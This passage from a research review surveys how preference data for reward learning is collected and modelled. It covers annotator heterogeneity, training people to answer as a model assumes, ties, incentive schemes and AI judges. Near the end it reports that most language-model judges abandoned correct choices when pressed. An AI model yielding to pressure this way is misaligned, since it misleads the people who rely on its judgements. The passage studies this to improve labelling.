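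Echenique and colleagues note that standard preference datasets don't record response times. Recording them would take very little effort. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) points out that response times can often be recovered from time stamps, even in experiments that weren't designed to measure them.

### Lukewarm coffee

A more detailed model can also be wrong. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical case in which two people compare coffees at different temperatures. One likes iced coffee and the other likes hot coffee. A system that pools their choices and assumes a single annotator learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither of them enjoys.

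They reproduced this with language models as annotators. One annotator liked short sentences and the other liked long ones, and the trained system wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator would have. When a single simulated annotator who liked both short and long sentences made the choices instead, the system learned to write both.

The obvious fix is to assume two annotators. This worked for the coffee choices, even without a record of who made each one, but the researchers had to know the number of groups in advance. The same approach failed on the sentences. Aouad and colleagues found a similar limit when they sorted their simulated people into groups and fitted a reward model to each group. Two groups did better than one, but three or five did worse than two, although the population contained 200 different people. Each person had answered only five questions,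 which is little evidence for sorting them. If two groups of equal size choose A 70% and 30% of the time on every question, sorting people by five answers puts about one in six in the wrong group.

The formula for a single annotator can also be wrong. Dumoulin and colleagues assumed that the simulated annotator that liked long sentences chose between texts in proportion to how likely it was to write them. Because every extra word makes a text less probable, this annotator preferred short sentences to long ones 97% of the time. After a correction for length, it did so 5% of the time. A learner that assumed one of these rules when the annotator followed the other would misjudge what the annotator liked.

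### How much detail the data can support

Suppose 1,000 annotators have labelled 100 comparisons each.

| What the learner adds | Extra numbers to estimate | Labels per extra number |
|---|---|---|
| One flip rate | 1 | 100,000 |
| A reliability for each annotator | 1,000 | 100 |
| Eight weights for each annotator | 8,000 | 12.5 |
| A weight for each label | 100,000 | 1 |

The further down the table a model is, the more its results depend on the penalty or starting assumption that fills in for missing data. A single flip rate is easy to estimate if the correct answers are known from another source, but it corrects the least. A reliability for each annotator can be estimated with 100 labels per person. It is a reasonable choice for factual questions, where departing from the consensus is usually a mistake, but it is the wrong model for matters of taste, however much data there is.

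Most of the best results also come from tests where the researchers created the faults themselves, using techniques such as random flips and simulated response times. A method designed for one fault should do well when that fault is the only one present. Real annotators have several at once, and a method that corrects for one can handle another wrongly. For example, response-time methods can treat quick, careless answers as strong preferences, and reliability scores can rate annotators with unusual tastes as careless.

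Distributional preference learning did detect the hidden instructions in HH-RLHF, but the dataset's designers already knew which instructions each annotator had followed. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that with this information one could train separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness and then combine them. The separate harmlessness model described earlier preferred harmful answers far less often than even the best of the cautious models, though on its own it was useless for judging helpfulness. Recording the context of a label, where possible, is likely to be easier and more reliable than inferring it afterwards.

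## Can people be brought to answer as the model assumes?

A designer can also leave the formula alone and change how annotators answer. Someone comparing two segments starts from what they value, works out some quantity for each segment, and usually picks the segment that does better on it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues try to change only the middle step, by getting people to compare segments by the quantity the algorithm assumes, such as the reward collected (partial return) or the quality of the decisions (regret).

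### Five experiments with small games

The experiments used the delivery game and two variations of it. In the delivery game, a van earns and loses money as it crosses a grid. Participants first learned what everything in the game was worth, then compared up to 50 pairs of segments. A choice matches the target model if the person picked the segment that the model ranks higher.

| What changed | Target model | People (changed / control) | Matching choices, control | Matching choices, changed | Learned reward |
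|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity shown on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Quantity shown on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
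| Question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| Question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |
| Question, in a game with chance | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | Better |
| Question, in a game with chance | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

The last column shows whether the learned rewards led to near-optimal play more often than rewards learned from the control group. The researchers judged this from graphs, without a statistical test.

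In the first experiment, the screen showed either the money the van had made in each segment or the money it had lost by not taking the best route. The researchers didn't tell participants to use these figures, but the answers of those who saw them matched the corresponding model 20 to 27 percentage points more often. This is only a proof of concept, because a designer who could calculate the figures would already know the reward function.

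Training people beforehand doesn't require those figures during labelling. Participants learned to calculate the relevant quantity, practised on pairs with feedback about which label was correct, and learned which ways of choosing to avoid. Both trained groups then matched their target about 75% of the time. But the researchers also changed the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the group trained on partial return answered "which path has the highest score so far?" The second question has a right answer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of training from the effect of asking people to calculate a score.

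The choices of the group trained on partial return fitted the model far better than the control group's did, yet the algorithm learned a worse reward from them. The likely reason, as in the original delivery game, is that learning from partial return requires pairs in which one segment ends early, and only 72 of the 500 pairs did. When the researchers added 50 computer-labelled pairs in which one van reached the goal early, near-optimal play became more common.

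An algorithm that assumed partial return also did well with choices from people trained on regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that it had learned advantages and used them as rewards, a mistake that is often harmless. So even if people can be brought to fit the assumed model, the model must also be able to recover the reward from the pairs they see.

The third experiment trained people on the delivery game and tested them on another, in which a spaceship crosses asteroid fields to reach Earth. Training on partial return carried over to the new game, but training on regret did not. The researchers suspect fatigue, since regret is harder to calculate and participants had two games to learn. People trained on regret found it harder to focus, but their average difficulty rating was only 2.4 on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), compared with 1.2 for the other group. They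 also rated themselves worse at working out the quantity, at 4.6 out of 7 compared with 6.0, so the calculation itself may have been the problem. The control group already matched regret 73% of the time, which left less room for improvement. The algorithm still learned better rewards from the regret-trained group, although that group's choices fitted the model no better, which is a reason to be cautious about the last column of the table.

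Changing only the question is the easiest method. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" raised matches with partial return by 10 points, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect on matches with regret. In the fifth experiment, tunnels sent the van to a random place, so a good decision could turn out badly. Regret measures only the quality of the decision, while change in expected return also includes luck. The researchers hoped that asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" would draw attention to where the van ended up. Instead, it significantly improved the fit with regret but not with change in expected return. The effect of a question is evidently hard to predict, so a designer would need to test the wording before relying on it.

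### How far the results reach

The significance tests treat every answer as independent, but the 500 or so answers in a typical group came from only ten people. If individuals' matching rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two groups of ten has a standard error of about 4.5 points. On that assumption, the 22-point gain from training on partial return is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the 7-point gain from training on regret could be.

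The researchers also excluded many participants for failing checks like those in the original delivery game. In the fourth experiment, they removed 33 of 60 people. In the second, they removed 9 of 19 from the control group and 9 of 19 from the group trained on partial return, but only 1 of 11 from the group trained on regret. The regret results therefore compare nearly everyone who had the training with about half of those who did not.

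Partial return and regret predict the same choices between single chatbot answers, so the method would matter mainly for longer tasks, where training is harder to design. On a small grid, a computer can work out which practice answers are correct, but for a long conversation, a trainer would first have to decide what makes a conversation good.

### Does only the expression change?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stress that they want to change how people express their values without changing the values themselves. Their experiments couldn't have detected a change in values, because they told participants what each coin and roadblock was worth. There is some evidence that people kept their own judgement while following the rule. When asked how often they agreed that the path with the higher score so far was better, people trained on partial return gave an average of 4.2 out of 7. People trained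 on regret averaged 6.3 on the corresponding question about their rule. So the partial return group often disagreed with the rule it was applying.

The distinction is harder to maintain when people form their preferences while answering, because there may be no settled reward function to leave unchanged. Wu cites a choice-blindness study in which researchers secretly reversed participants' answers to political questions, and the participants' voting intentions shifted. In the ultimatum-game experiments by Treiman and colleagues, people's behaviour remained changed after the AI's training ended. An annotator who spends months getting feedback on which answers are "correct" might likewise come to prefer those answers.

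The designer chooses the target model. This choice would be purely technical if people followed the model exactly and the algorithm assumed the same model and had suitable data, because either model could then recover the same reward. When people follow the model only partly, the wording can affect what the system learns. For example, a confident guess may beat a clarifying question if annotators compare the immediate outcomes of the two replies, but the clarifying question may win if they compare the quality of the decisions.

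Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that a designer could collect people's judgements about both outcomes and decisions. With a lottery, comparing outcomes would show that winning is better than losing, while comparing decisions would show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

In practice, developers' instructions cover much more than how to compare responses. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, point out that developers tell annotators in advance how to interpret good behaviour, then filter out or merge their disagreements. They regard RLHF as partly a form of content moderation, because it determines what a system may say. After reading OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onwards, they conclude that developers disclose too little for outsiders to assess how well the process reflects different people's values.

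### Labels as survey answers

D'Alonzo and colleagues also treat RLHF as survey research, and find that it falls short of that field's standards. Survey researchers are expected to define the population they want to represent, check that a question measures the intended concept, and justify how they combine and interpret the answers. *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* finds weaknesses in all three areas. *AAPOR short course 2026* (2026), a course on survey methods, applies a similar framework to labelling. It covers errors in the labels themselves and errors that arise before anyone answers, such as leaving some kinds of item out of the dataset.

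Ghafouri and colleagues propose checks based on survey research. A designer can repeat an item, reword it, change the order of the options, or ask several questions about the same value. In their own small survey, about 13% of annotators gave inconsistent scores to prompts that differed only slightly in wording.

These consistency checks would miss an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting". To find differences in interpretation, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they understood the question, or using a statistical test called differential item functioning. This test looks for items that two groups answer differently even when their other answers suggest similar views. It is not yet known whether filtering or reweighting labels after the consistency checks produces a better reward model.

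### Letting people call a tie

The Bradley–Terry formula has no ties, so forcing people to choose already makes them answer as the model assumes. Developers often discard close pairs as well. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Llama 3, whose developers dropped pairs of similar answers before training on preferences.

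One of their alternatives uses a formula that Rao and Kupper published in 1967. A person calls a tie if the difference they perceive is smaller than a threshold, t:

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B) − t))

P(B chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(B) − r(A) − t))

The remaining probability goes to a tie. With t at about 1.1, people call a tie half the time when the answers are equally good. With a reward gap of 2, they choose A 71% of the time, call a tie 25%, and choose B 4%. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) fits reward models using a Bradley–Terry model with ties.

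Chen and colleagues tested the idea on translation and summarisation. Adding close pairs to ordinary direct preference optimisation, with one answer marked as the winner, made the trained systems worse. Marking the pairs as ties and using the new formula avoided this loss and kept the systems closer to their earlier versions. But the researchers used automatic scores to identify the ties, so the experiments don't show how people would use a tie button.

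Training may also change how often people admit to being unsure. In the second experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the control group answered "can't tell" on 27 of 500 pairs, compared with 3 for the group trained on partial return and 9 for the group trained on regret. A person who has learned a rule can nearly always use it to give an answer, even when they have no preference.

Letting people decline to choose and repeating questions both reveal information that forced choices hide, but a designer doesn't need to do either for the whole dataset. Saravanan and colleagues suggest repeating questions on a smaller calibration set and give a simple rule for using the results. If people too often have no preference, the designer asks for more information or leaves the question unresolved. Otherwise, the designer personalises the system if persistent disagreement is high and averages the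 answers if it is low. The simulations used a threshold of 0.15 for both quantities, but a real designer would have to decide how much disagreement justifies personalisation.

### Paying for careful answers

Pay can encourage annotators to be careful if the designer can measure their care. Liu and colleagues prefer to measure it by repeating questions rather than by comparing answers with an expert's. Suppose that careful annotators and the expert each have a 70% chance of choosing the more popular answer. An annotator who is careful on every question will match the expert 58% of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of the questions will match 56.4% of the time. Repeated questions separate the two much better. If careful people have no firm answer to a fifth of the questions, the careful annotator will repeat 90% of their answers and the one who sometimes guesses will repeat 82%.

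They then analyse two ways of paying for measured quality. A bonus scheme pays a fixed amount to anyone who passes a threshold, while a linear scheme raises pay steadily with the score. Both schemes fall short of what the company could achieve if it could observe quality directly. With n monitored items, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n under linear pay and 1/√(n log n) under a bonus. Going from 20 monitored items to 200 would cut the shortfall to a tenth under linear pay and to about a quarter under a bonus. No contract can make the shortfall shrink at a faster rate than linear pay does. These results are theoretical and assume that annotators weigh pay against effort, so they don't show how real annotators would respond.

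Paying annotators for consistency could reward consistency that doesn't reflect their preferences. Someone who always picks the longer answer without reading would earn full pay. An honest annotator who finds two answers nearly equal will sometimes choose differently the second time, and the size of that small gap can't be estimated with the Bradley–Terry model without such variation. If annotators protected their pay by settling close calls with a shared rule, the learned gaps on those pairs would be too large.

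*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) tests paying people for correct answers instead. The researchers recruited 90 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. They mixed seven ordinary comparisons from a safety dataset with questions whose answers were already known, and offered a bonus for getting all of those questions right. The results suggested that well-chosen questions of this kind help identify good annotators.

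*Users as Annotators* (2025) extends the idea to ordinary chatbot users. Users see answers from two models, one known to be stronger, and the method treats a preference for the stronger model's answers as a sign of a good annotator. Both methods work best when there is a right answer. A user who sincerely prefers the weaker model's style would look like a poor annotator, and filtering would remove that preference from the data.

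### Replacing people with AI judges

A designer can avoid managing annotators by having a language model compare the answers. Wu tested whether such judges are harder to mislead than the people in the choice-blindness experiment. Fifteen models from eight providers compared pairs of answers and explained their choices. Wu then calmly told each model that it had chosen the other answer and asked why that answer was better. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33% of the time.

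The human participants had let 91% of swaps pass, but the models had an easier test because their original choice and reasons were still in the conversation. In another version, the models first gave only the letter of their choice. Four of the fifteen were then significantly easier to mislead, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still detected nearly all the false statements. Models were also more likely to accept a false statement when their first preference had been weak.

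In a separate condition, Wu correctly stated which answer the model had chosen but openly pressed it to change it. Most models gave in, with a median rate of 91.4% across the 13 models with usable results. A model could therefore correct a false record of its choice and still change that choice when someone objected.

A developer can ask the judge once and record its verdict without arguing, so this doesn't mean that 91% of AI labels are unreliable. The result matters more if judges discuss their verdicts with one another or if the answers they judge contain arguments for their own quality. All fifteen models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

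AI labelling can also introduce the same error throughout a dataset. Wu cites UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset rated by GPT-4. Months after its release, someone found a scoring bug by manual inspection, and correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

A model's own biases are harder to find this way, because its labels can be perfectly consistent and still differ from what people want, as the results of *AlpacaFarm* suggest. A designer who uses an AI judge still needs people's answers to detect such a difference.
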